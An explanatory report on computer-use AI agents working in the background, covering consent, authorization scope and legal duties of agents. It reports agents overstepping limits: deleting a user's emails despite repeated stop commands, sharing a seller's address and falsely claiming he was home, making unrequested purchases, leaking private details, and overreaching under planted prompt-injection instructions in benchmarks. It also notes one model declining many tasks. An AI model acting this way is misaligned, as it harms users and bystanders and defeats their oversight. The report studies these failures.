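# Letting AI agents use a computer unseen: consent and visibility

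## What does it mean for an AI program to use a computer unseen?

A computer-use agent is an AI program that carries out a task by operating software itself. An ordinary chatbot might explain how to book a train, while a computer-use agent opens the booking site, picks the train and fills in the form. The user states the goal in plain words and the agent works out the steps.

Until recently, an agent running on someone's own computer more or less took it over, moving the pointer and opening windows while the owner waited. Over the past year, agents have begun to work in the background, so the owner can now write a letter in one window while the agent works in another, or can leave the room. OpenAI was the first to bring background operation to the Mac, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac*. Anthropic followed with Claude in early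 September 2026, as Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported. Google added computer control to its Gemini app for the Mac on 19 November, matching what other popular assistants already offered, as Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026) noted.

Unseen operation means that an agent acts on a user's machine or accounts while the user is not watching. It need not be secret, since the user may have arranged it herself, for example by giving the agent a task before going to bed.

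Suppose she has asked the agent to file last month's expense claims overnight. The task needs her receipts, a few emails (a hotel booking, some train tickets) and one website, her employer's claims portal. But the agent can reach every file on her laptop, her whole mailbox and every account her browser is signed in to. The case is invented but plausible. When GitHub (2026), the software-hosting company, added computer use to its Copilot assistant in October, its demonstration video showed Copilot working through an expense report in the Safari browser.

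### One cycle at a time

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, reviewed 87 such agents and described what they have in common. The agent first observes the computer through a screenshot or a structured list of the named buttons, fields and menus on the screen. The list comes from a web page's HTML code or from a desktop program's accessibility tree, a description of the interface that screen readers for blind users also rely on. The AI model then uses the observation and the user's instruction to produce one action. If that action is a phrase such as "click the submit button", a step called grounding turns it into something the machine can execute, such as a click at particular screen coordinates. The software executes the action, the agent observes the computer again, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent reaches a step limit.

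In symbols, the simplest version is aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, i). At step t, the agent draws an action aₜ from a probability distribution π that depends on the current observation oₜ and the instruction i. Most agents also need some memory of earlier steps. Because the agent samples its actions, the same instruction can lead to different steps on different nights, so a user who watched the task go well in October can't be sure it will go the same way in November.

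*Computer Use*, Nous Research's manual for its Hermes Agent, gives a worked example of the cycle. The user asks the agent to find the latest email from Stripe, a payments company, and summarize what Stripe wants. The agent captures the mail program's window, with a number on every button, sidebar item and message row. It clicks element 14, the search field, types "from:stripe" and presses Return. It captures the window again, which now shows the results, clicks the top one, reads the message and writes the summary. The expense claims would require repeating the same few steps many more times.

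The agent has a partial view too, since a screenshot may show only the program in front and not everything else that is running. In a review of work up to 2024, Sager and colleagues found that agents usually took screenshots only after their own actions, on the assumption that nothing changes in between. That assumption is unreliable when a person is using the computer at the same time. If she moves the receipts folder while the agent is halfway through it, the agent may base its next step on an outdated screenshot.

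### Clicking, commands and tools

An agent can move and click the mouse as a person would, or it can write and run a short program or shell command, for instance to rename forty receipts at once. It can also call a tool, a ready-made function such as "send email" that connects directly to a service and needs no window.

Developers generally prefer more direct routes than operating the screen. Claude first tries a connector (Anthropic's word for a link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and operates the screen only if neither works, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Anthropic's reason is that connectors are faster and fail less often. Clicking remains useful for what GitHub describes as legacy software, which an agent can't use any other way. Many companies' expense systems are probably in this category.

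This ordering affects what a user can see, because a click produces something on a screen that a person could watch and a connector call doesn't. A user watching her screen could still miss the agent reading her mail through a connector. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to the company's Codex agent, also warns that changes made through desktop apps may not appear in the pane where users review the agent's work until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks them.

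### Where the agent runs, and what the user sees

In the simplest arrangement, the agent works in the user's own windows and moves the user's pointer. Claude still offers this as a setting called "Full control". The user can see each click but can hardly use the computer for anything else while the agent works.

Background operation on the same machine takes some engineering, because a desktop computer normally has one pointer and sends keystrokes to one window at a time. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) introduces an open-source driver that works around this on the Mac, and defines background computer use as use in which the user's cursor doesn't move, the keyboard focus doesn't change and the system doesn't switch desktops. Hermes uses the same driver. It reads the accessibility tree of the target window and sends each click directly to that program without using the shared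 pointer, so the mail program in the Stripe example never comes to the front.

What the user sees then depends on what the developer chose to show. Gemini works in a background window and has a preview pane in its chat window, according to *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026); Google's product manager promised that users can "watch every step live". Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard alone, generally waits while the user is typing, and asks before it first takes over the full screen in a session. Hermes can draw a second, tinted cursor that moves to where the agent is clicking. Nous Research regards this cursor as cosmetic and turns it off by default on the Mac, where it wastes processor time, and on many Linux machines. An agent can therefore be working on a Mac without a moving cursor to show that it is active.

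Another arrangement gives the agent its own account. Microsoft began previewing an "agent workspace" in Windows in late 2025. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes it as a separate Windows session in which the agent has its own desktop and a limited view of the user's. Programs that Copilot operates there run under the agent's account rather than the user's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* reports that the user can watch Copilot work or minimize it and do something else. As a side effect, people using the early preview could get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" if they tried to shut down their PC during a Copilot task.

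A virtual machine or sandbox, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, further separates the agent's activity from the user's. When Hermes runs in one, its driver works on the sandbox's own display and can access only what the sandbox contains. The user doesn't see this work on her screen unless she opens a view of the sandbox.

The agent may also run on someone else's hardware. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots and Meta's Muse can both keep working while the user's computer is offline. The user of a remote agent sees messages, results and any changes in her accounts. Such an agent could file the expense claims with her laptop shut if the receipts were online. Claude's computer use, by contrast, would need the laptop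 awake and the app open all night.

Some products work across more than one of these places. Cowork is the part of Claude meant for longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*, its session and shell commands run on Anthropic's servers, but it can reach local files, the browser and the screen only through the desktop app. "Is it running on my computer?" may therefore not have a yes-or-no answer, and it is often more useful to ask which files and accounts the agent can touch.

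### Three kinds of unawareness

A user is unaware of the capability when she does not know that a program able to act for her is installed or switched on. This can happen without any bad intent. In the Windows preview, the setting is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so enables it for every user of the PC. A teenager with an account on the family computer might not know it is on, though in builds from December 2025 Windows asks by default before an agent gets into a user's folders, so he might find out then. Hermes installs its desktop driver with the rest of the program unless the user opts out. The driver does nothing by itself, but some users will have it without having thought about it.

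She is unaware of the activity when she knows about the agent but not that it is acting now. For example, she may have told it in spring to file her claims on the first of every month and then forgotten. Ordinary software already has a mild form of this problem. Before this year's macOS 27, quitting the Gemini app removed the sign in the Dock that it was running, even though a Gemini process continued in the background, as 9to5Mac described. The new system shows a grey dot and offers a command to stop the process. A running process is not necessarily an agent taking actions, but someone who thinks the app is closed has no reason to check.

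She is unaware of the actions when she knows the agent is working on a task but not which steps it takes, as in the original story, where she is asleep while the agent submits the claims.

Someone who doesn't know that an agent can use her computer can hardly know when it is running or what it does, but she may know about the capability and still be unaware of the activity or the actions. Unawareness of the capability raises the question of who may install or enable an agent and whom they have to ask first. For the activity, the questions are how the user should be shown that something is running and how she can stop it. Unawareness of the actions is harder to object to, since not having to follow every step is much of the reason for delegating. The questions there are which steps should interrupt her and what she can find out afterwards. A remedy for one kind of unawareness may do nothing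 for another. A good preview pane doesn't help the teenager who has never heard of the agent, and a thorough installation screen won't show anyone what happened to the claims on Tuesday night.

### Consent, permission and scope

It is easy to say that the user "gave the agent access" and to run together three separate things.

Consent is a decision by a person who understands at least roughly what she is agreeing to. Technical permission is what the operating system, app or website will let the agent do. Authorization scope is what the user has allowed, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do. An action outside that scope is overreach, even if it does no harm.

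In OpenAI's Codex, for example, the technical permissions have little to do with the task. On a Mac, the user first grants two system permissions, one that lets Codex see the screen and one that lets it click and type. Codex then asks separately before it uses each app, and the user can answer "Always allow". Neither step limits Codex to expense claims, so if she approves her browser to let it reach the claims portal, it can also interact with any other page where she is signed in, which may well include her bank.

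An administrator who turns on the Windows setting gives permission for every user of the PC, including those who haven't consented. A user's consent also doesn't always give an agent permission. For example, Codex cannot log in as an administrator or approve a security prompt, even if the user wants it to. An action can also have effects beyond the agent's permissions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that can use an email app but not the Chrome browser. If the agent clicks a link in an email, Chrome may still open. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

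Scope is the hardest of the three to pin down, because most of it goes unsaid. "File last month's expense claims" clearly covers opening the receipts, searching the mailbox for the hotel's invoice and pressing Submit on the portal, but not reading her letters from the doctor or deleting the receipts afterwards. It is less clear whether the agent may write to the hotel in her name to ask for a missing invoice, or guess which project to charge. A human assistant would probably ask, or would know from experience. The agent's permissions don't resolve either question, since they allow both actions. The hotel and the portal may not notice if the agent goes beyond what she meant to allow. OpenAI warns that websites may treat an agent's approved clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's own account.

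## How often do agents do more than they were asked?

In tests designed to provoke overreach, recent agents did more than they were asked in about one run in five. The rate in everyday use is much less certain, because users can't report overreach they never discover. The limited evidence comes from publicly reported incidents and from experiments in which researchers wrote down beforehand what the user had allowed.

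### Two documented cases

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), watched the agent OpenClaw start deleting the emails in her Gmail inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

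Unlike Yue, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, couldn't see what his agent was doing. In late September he let Meta's Muse agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day, partly as an experiment. By his account, reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse agreed to sell his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timings from a message Muse sent Robb that night. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, Muse told him "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, and he left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. These times are Muse's own report and could be wrong.

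Meta and Robb disagree about whether Muse asked for permission first. David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar reports Meta had looked into before, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb says it asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already outside. It is also unclear what Robb had authorized. Selling a keyboard for pickup eventually requires giving out an address, so sharing it may not have been overreach in itself. But an instruction to sell a keyboard seems much less likely to cover falsely telling a stranger that Robb was at home.

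### What the incident record contains

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They started from two public collections, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked news reports and dropped 255 cases because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and the people around it.

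Wang and colleagues use "agent" broadly, so their 695 incidents include some with chatbots and Amazon's Alexa. In one, an Alexa played loud music at 2 am in an empty flat until the police unplugged it. In 453 of the incidents (65%), the person was involved in each thing the system did. Only the other 242 involve a system that took the lead while the person delegated, approved or looked on, as someone does when she leaves an agent to file her expense claims.

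The most common kind of failure is what Wang and colleagues call boundary violation, in which the agent goes further than the user understood she had delegated. They found it in 261 incidents, and the system took the lead in 91 of them. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another kind of failure, found in 60 incidents, the user could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it in time. The system took the lead in 54 of those.

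These counts can't give a rate, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the collections contain only what somebody thought worth publishing and don't count the runs that went well. The search also missed incidents. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out, 23 belonged in the study, which would suggest roughly 230 missed incidents in all. An agent that deletes an inbox is also more likely to make the news than one that opens a letter from the user's doctor and does nothing with it.

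### Writing the scope down in advance

To measure how often agents do more than they were asked, researchers need a known number of runs and a clear statement of what the user allowed in each. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides both in a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, released in October. Each task has an "authorization contract" made up of the user's instruction in plain language, a list of completion criteria, and a list of actions outside the authorization scope. A run completes the task if the agent meets at least one of the criteria, and it counts as overreach if the agent performs at least one of the out-of-scope actions. Zhang and colleagues judge the two separately, so an agent can complete the task and overreach in the same run.

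In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum about it. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it overreaches by also posting a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code. A contract for the expense claims might put "writes to the hotel in the user's name" in O, which would settle in advance whether the agent may do that, since the user's instruction doesn't cover it.

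The researchers began with 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which they found in forums, news reports, research papers and legal and policy documents. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. The agent works in a sandbox where it can overreach but can also finish the job without doing so. It isn't told which actions count as overreach. It can ask questions of a simulated user, played by another AI model, who refuses any out-of-scope proposal.

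Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort, which governs how much a model works through a problem before acting. They ran each model in three harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and runs its cycle of observing and acting. The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and its verdict on overreach matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

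Agents overreached in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. It also depended on the harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

| Model | Overreach, all runs | Under ordinary pressure | Under malicious instructions | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
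| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 18.4% | 11.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 25.1% | 17.2% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 28.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |

The two middle columns cover only a matched subset of the tasks.

Agents overreached in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs they completed, almost the same share as in all runs, so a finished job was little evidence that the agent had stayed in scope. A user who finds in the morning that her claims were filed correctly therefore learns very little about what else the agent did overnight.

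On average, more reasoning didn't help, with overreach at 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect varied by model. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes are statistically significant, so whether to raise the effort may depend on the model.

### Ordinary pressure and planted instructions

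Every AuthorizationBench task contains something that pushes the agent toward overreach. Usually it is an instruction that is vague about where to stop, an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user asked about, or a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. Other tasks use prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The planted text may be a command to take a specific action or a forged approval that makes the agent think it has more authority than it does.

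Agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under injection, where commands are planted for the agent to follow. The test used 87 matched pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure, and all four models overreached more often under ordinary pressure. One possible reason is that developers train models to recognise planted commands, whereas ordinary pressure, such as an untidy inbox, doesn't look like an attack. Security against outsiders would not prevent many of these failures, because they happen without an attacker.

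The injection figures are still high. The best of the four models overreached in 11.7% of runs that contained an injection and the worst in 24.9%. An attacker can plant the same text in thousands of messages, so even the lower rate would give him many successes. But these rates may overstate how often the attacks worked, because some of the agents might have overreached anyway. Finding out how many would take a version of each task with no pressure at all. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to agents built to work in a browser. None of the three harnesses they used operates a whole desktop by sight, and an agent that does could do better or worse.

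### Does it help if the agent asks?

In 31.8% of runs, the agent asked the user something before finishing. Agents overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and task domain, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overreach were about 40% lower when the agent had asked.

Asking is correlated with less overreach, but this doesn't show that asking more would reduce it. Agents may ask mainly in tasks where the boundary is easy to spot, and they might have behaved well in those tasks anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often of the four models and still overreached more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked the user anything, 214 (68%) contained no question until after the first overreach. Robb similarly says that Muse consulted him after the buyer had arrived.

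The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It always replied, and it had instructions to refuse anything out of scope, however the agent phrased the request. Real users get tired of prompts and may approve them without reading them. A user who is asleep doesn't answer, so the agent has to wait or decide for itself.

### Why one in five is not a field rate

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which an agent had already overreached, and kept the conditions that had tempted it. Ordinary tasks presumably offer less temptation on average, so the real rate could be well below 19.2%. Other features of the test tend to lower the measured rate. The judge looked only for the actions listed in O, so it missed any other overreach. Runs also ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, while an agent left alone overnight has far longer to overreach. The benchmark is better suited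 to comparing agents than to predicting what one will do on a particular laptop.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what she authorized. This is right as an average, since 5 × 0.192 = 0.96, but the number will vary from one set of five tasks to another. If each task carried the same independent risk of 19.2%, the chance that all five stayed in scope would be 0.808⁵, or about 34%. The chance of at least one overreach would therefore be about 66%, and of two or more about 25%. The chance of at least one would be 43% with the best configuration and 79% with the worst.

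The independence assumption is doubtful, though, at least when an agent repeats a task. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If overreach was about as likely on those tasks as on the rest, and the runs were independent, about 47% of the sets of three (1 − 0.808³) should have included at least one overreach. The actual figure was 24.3%. Evidently, the same agent tends to overstep on the same tasks and not on others.

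This is fairly good news for a user who hands over the same expense claims every month, provided she checks the first few runs properly and finds nothing wrong. It is less informative about five different errands. The 66% shows how quickly a moderate risk per task adds up over a week of delegating, but it isn't a forecast for any particular user.

### Telling people too much

An agent can also overreach by sharing information it was allowed to read. It may be allowed to read the user's calendar and write to her manager, but still go wrong by mentioning a medical appointment in the message. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested for this using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a shopping list may be fine to share with family but out of place in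 a note to a colleague.

Each of the 117 scenarios lists items the agent's message must include and items it must leave out, and the agent can see both sets of items in the user's apps. None of the requests is hostile. In one, the user asks the agent to check her to-do list and send a quick message with what remains to Nora, who wants a status update. Claude Opus 4.7 sent Nora all twelve items on the list, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

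On average, the 15 agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of them did so in more than half. Agents that did the task well could still leak often. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the recipient needed in 96.6% of scenarios, the highest rate, but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything needed in 81.2% and leaked in only 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

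Like AuthorizationBench's, these rates come from a stress test. Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with an automated search that favoured cases in which stand-in agents both finished the task and leaked, and they say the figures are for ranking agents. In most of the study, the agent received the apps' contents as text and only had to write the message. When two agents operated the apps through the actual interface, both still leaked. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These are too few runs to give a precise rate.

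Much of this looks like carelessness that better instructions can reduce. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of added instructions on three models. One required the agent to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing anything. In runs where the agents attempted the task, leaks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, depending on the instructions, and the messages more often contained what they were supposed to. A separate filter that edited each message before it was sent also reduced leaks, but it had no information about the task and removed so much that the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

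Agents reveal information about their users through what they do as well as what they write. *SPILLage* (2026) covers 1,080 runs by web agents on live shopping sites and finds five times as much oversharing through actions as through text. For example, if a user has told her agent about a health condition, the agent might reveal it to a shop through the filters it clicks, without typing anything about it.

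### Lasting damage

The evidence doesn't establish that most overreach leaves the user with only a little tidying up. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of the overreaching runs came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, such as adding a reaction to one's own code submission, but that share mostly reflects how many such tasks the researchers included. The matched pairs are more informative. In these, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm would follow.

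The incident record doesn't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues found 42 of their 695 cases in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. The two collections have no field for whether an outcome could be undone, so the other 653 cases may not all have ended well. Robb and his buyer made amends, but Yue's emails were gone. Sometimes the loss falls on someone who never used the agent. In one case, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't give the member the place back.

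## When is it acceptable to let a program act unseen?

A user may leave an agent unwatched if the task is hers to delegate, she understood roughly what she was handing over, and she can find out what the agent did and stop it before it does serious harm. These conditions are harder to meet with current agents than they look. She also can't consent on behalf of other people the agent affects, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list.

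### The case for not watching

People routinely let others act for them out of sight. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a law-school textbook, gives two reasons to delegate: to get more done than one could alone, and to leave decisions to an expert. A client would waste her time if she sat beside her tax accountant and repeated each of his answers as her own decision, and a user would waste hers watching an AI agent enter forty receipts.

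The moral argument starts from the fact that a user's expense claim is her own business. She may ask a bookkeeper to do it and go home while he works. If she knowingly picks an agent instead, anyone who wants to stop her for her own good owes her a reason. Requiring her to watch would also remove most of the benefit. Some people can't watch the screen at all, such as a blind user who has an agent work through a badly designed website.

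People accept a backup that runs unseen at 3 am and a bookkeeper who works unwatched, but neither comparison is enough to show that an agent may go unwatched. The backup copies the same folders every night, so its owner knows in advance what it will do. The bookkeeper is less predictable, but he has a fair idea of what his client would mind, and he can lose his job or be sued if he ignores it. An agent chooses its own steps, as the bookkeeper does, but it has nothing to lose.

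### The case against

The user agreed to a goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it. She wanted her claims filed and may never have considered whether the agent would write to the hotel. With a bookkeeper this rarely matters, because she can guess how he will do the job. She has much less basis for guessing what an agent will do, because its steps can vary from run to run and agents often overreached in tests.

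Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows as they give up more control, partly because an error in one step feeds into the next. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to call, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They conclude that nobody should build agents that write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. They accept that agents can save time and help disabled people, but they prefer semi-autonomous systems in which a human keeps some control.

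Their conclusion rests on a review of products and earlier research, since nobody had measured the harm at each level. It is also about control, which is different from visibility. A user could watch a fully autonomous agent closely or leave a very limited one alone all night. An agent that writes a short script to rename receipts is already at the top of their scale, even if a sandbox confines it to one folder and so keeps it within predefined constraints. Their argument is a good reason to restrict what an unwatched agent can do, but I don't think it rules out unseen operation, and they don't claim that it does.

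Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to the access itself. She told Nolan in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (2025) that an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages to do its job, and that attackers could exploit that access. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, but an agent on one of those devices can read them too. Ordinary apps don't have such broad access. For example, the Signal app can't open the user's calendar, Whittaker said in remarks that Computer Weekly reported.

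Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is among those who want agents to have this much access. He predicted that Copilot would be able to do a user's Christmas shopping by following the family's group chats to learn who wants what. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that Whittaker replied that this would require access to the user's credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the ability to message her siblings in her name. She said this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor" in Signal's case.

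Suleyman's shopper would save people a tedious job, and many would want it. Whittaker doubts that such conveniences are worth what users give up, but users can judge that for themselves if they know what they are giving up. Her security argument is harder to answer, because it holds even if the agent does exactly as it is told: anyone who hijacks an agent with access to everything gains the same access. The argument is much weaker against an agent that can open only a receipts folder and a claims portal.

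### What valid consent requires

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a standard work in medical ethics, sets out the usual conditions for informed consent. Disclosure means the person receives the information that matters to her decision, and understanding means she takes it in. Voluntariness means nobody controls the decision through force, threats or manipulation. Competence means she is able to make this kind of decision.

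Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In one, a person autonomously authorizes something, and in the other, she merely satisfies an institution's rules for obtaining consent, for example by signing a form. A user who clicks "Always allow" has consented in the institutional sense, but whether she has authorized anything depends on what she understood when she clicked.

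A user may not need to understand much to give consent. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that a person must know only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. On this view, she needn't know how an AI model works or predict each click. But she and the recipient of her consent must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. They don't share one if she believes she has approved only the filing of her claims, while the software treats her approval as covering every page where she is signed in.

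A user who doesn't know about the capability has not consented to it. Nobody disclosed it to her, so she had nothing to understand, and she made no decision that could be voluntary or competent. The teenager on the family PC is in this position. A parent can make some decisions for a child who isn't yet competent to make them, but the teenager has not consented just because a parent clicked to agree.

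The case is less clear when the user is unaware of the activity. The user who scheduled her monthly claims in spring may have met all four conditions at the time, and forgetting doesn't withdraw consent, just as a bank can keep paying a standing order that its customer has forgotten. But her situation can change. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US law on people who act for others, states that a human agent's authority ends once he should realize from the circumstances that the person he acts for would no longer agree. If she changed jobs in August, a bookkeeper would stop sending claims to her old employer. A person can also lose the competence to decide, for example through dementia, and under the Restatement the agent's authority ends once he has notice that the loss is permanent. A scheduled AI agent might never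 notice either change. And if the user doesn't know there is anything to stop, her continued silence isn't much of a voluntary choice.

People can often validly consent to actions they are unaware of. A patient can agree to an operation without hearing about every stitch, and a user can agree to have her claims filed without approving every click. But she needs to know what kinds of things the agent may do, what it can access, and that it sometimes oversteps those limits. Her choice may not be voluntary if her employer insists that she run the agent on her own laptop. Competence to consent varies with the task. A thirteen-year-old can probably let an agent sort his homework folder, but not buy a car.

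Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, doubts that consent is enough. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that even careful people can't protect themselves one decision at a time, because too many organizations hold their data and much of the harm comes from combining pieces that seemed innocuous when they were handed over. Agents add to the problem because they can infer personal facts from how people use them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, gives the example of an agent that could infer something about a user's eyesight because she often asks it to read messages aloud. No disclosure at installation could list everything an agent will learn in this way.

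In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as something between full consent and none, so that such consent permits less and leaves duties on whoever relies on it. That seems about right for "Always allow", though his criticism applies less to the task itself. The user wants her claims filed and can check in the morning that they were, so her consent to that is fairly strong, but her consent to what the developer does with the emails the agent read along the way is much weaker.

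### How far does a permission reach?

Even valid consent covers only some actions. As Manson notes in *The Scope of Consent*, letting a guest into your home doesn't permit him to kiss you or allow anyone else to enter. Tom Dougherty examines what sets the limit in his 2021 book of the same title. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard illustrates the problem by asking whether a friend who has permission to stay in her summer house may bring his dog.

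Dougherty argues that what an owner has permitted depends neither on what she privately intended nor on what she successfully communicated, because the public meaning of her words can cover more than she had in mind. If someone tells a friend to "bring your dog" while wrongly picturing a golden retriever, the friend may still bring his Labrador.

Dougherty's own answer turns on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the principle in full. In simpler terms, one person's consent covers another's action if and only if:

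- she has given consent and not revoked it;
- the reliable evidence available to the other person sufficiently supports the view that she meant it to cover that action;
- the evidence he would have after making the inquiries he ought to make also supports it.

The higher the stakes, the more evidence the agent needs before acting. If the hotel's invoice is missing, the agent might have enough evidence to ask the hotel for a copy, since this is a small step that the user has perhaps taken herself in other months. But guessing which project to charge could put a false statement in her employer's accounts under her name, so the agent ought to ask her first. If she is asleep, it can save that claim as a draft.

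Woodard objects that the principle demands a lot. Someone applying it has to weigh conventions, past dealings, personality and how bad a mistake would be. Two people who disagree about a permission will probably also disagree about what was reasonable. This is a serious problem for an agent, which may know far less about the user than a friend would.

Ichikawa thinks Dougherty conflates whether someone consented with whether the other person took enough care to find out. In his example, a neighbour asks to use his yard and he says yes, but a passing train drowns out the answer. Ichikawa holds that he did consent, and that the neighbour should still check before inviting friends over. On Dougherty's principle, the consent doesn't cover the gathering until the neighbour has better evidence. On both views, an agent that receives a garbled reply from the user's phone should ask again. The developer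 is most plausibly responsible for making sure it does, since the developer decides when the agent asks.

### What the law expects of a human agent

Courts have long dealt with vague instructions. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under her control. He has authority to take steps necessary or incidental to her request, as he reasonably understands it. In one of Open Casebook's examples, someone who drives a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. An assistant given five dollars to fetch a coffee probably may not buy a $12,000 espresso machine.

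A 2009 Nebraska case, *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, involved a situation similar to an agent filling in forms. Frank Koricic signed his mother's nursing home admission papers while she was in her room. They included an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the mandatory papers but not the arbitration agreement, because she could have been admitted without it. An expenses portal might likewise require a declaration that the receipts are genuine and then offer optional new terms. By the court's reasoning, a computer-use agent should not accept the optional terms.

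Three duties in the Restatement are directly relevant to unwatched work. Section 8.09 requires the agent to act only within his actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. If he exceeds that authority, he must compensate her for any money she loses as a result, according to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. Section 8.11 requires him to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that she would want to know or that matter to his duties. Section 8.12 requires him to keep her property separate from other people's and to account for money and property he receives or pays out for her.

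None of this requires the principal to watch. Her bookkeeper tells her the next morning that one invoice is missing and that he has written to the hotel. She can tell him not to bother her with certain kinds of information, as DeMott notes, so the law lets her choose not to know. She can also give new instructions or dismiss him at any time, even if that breaks their contract.

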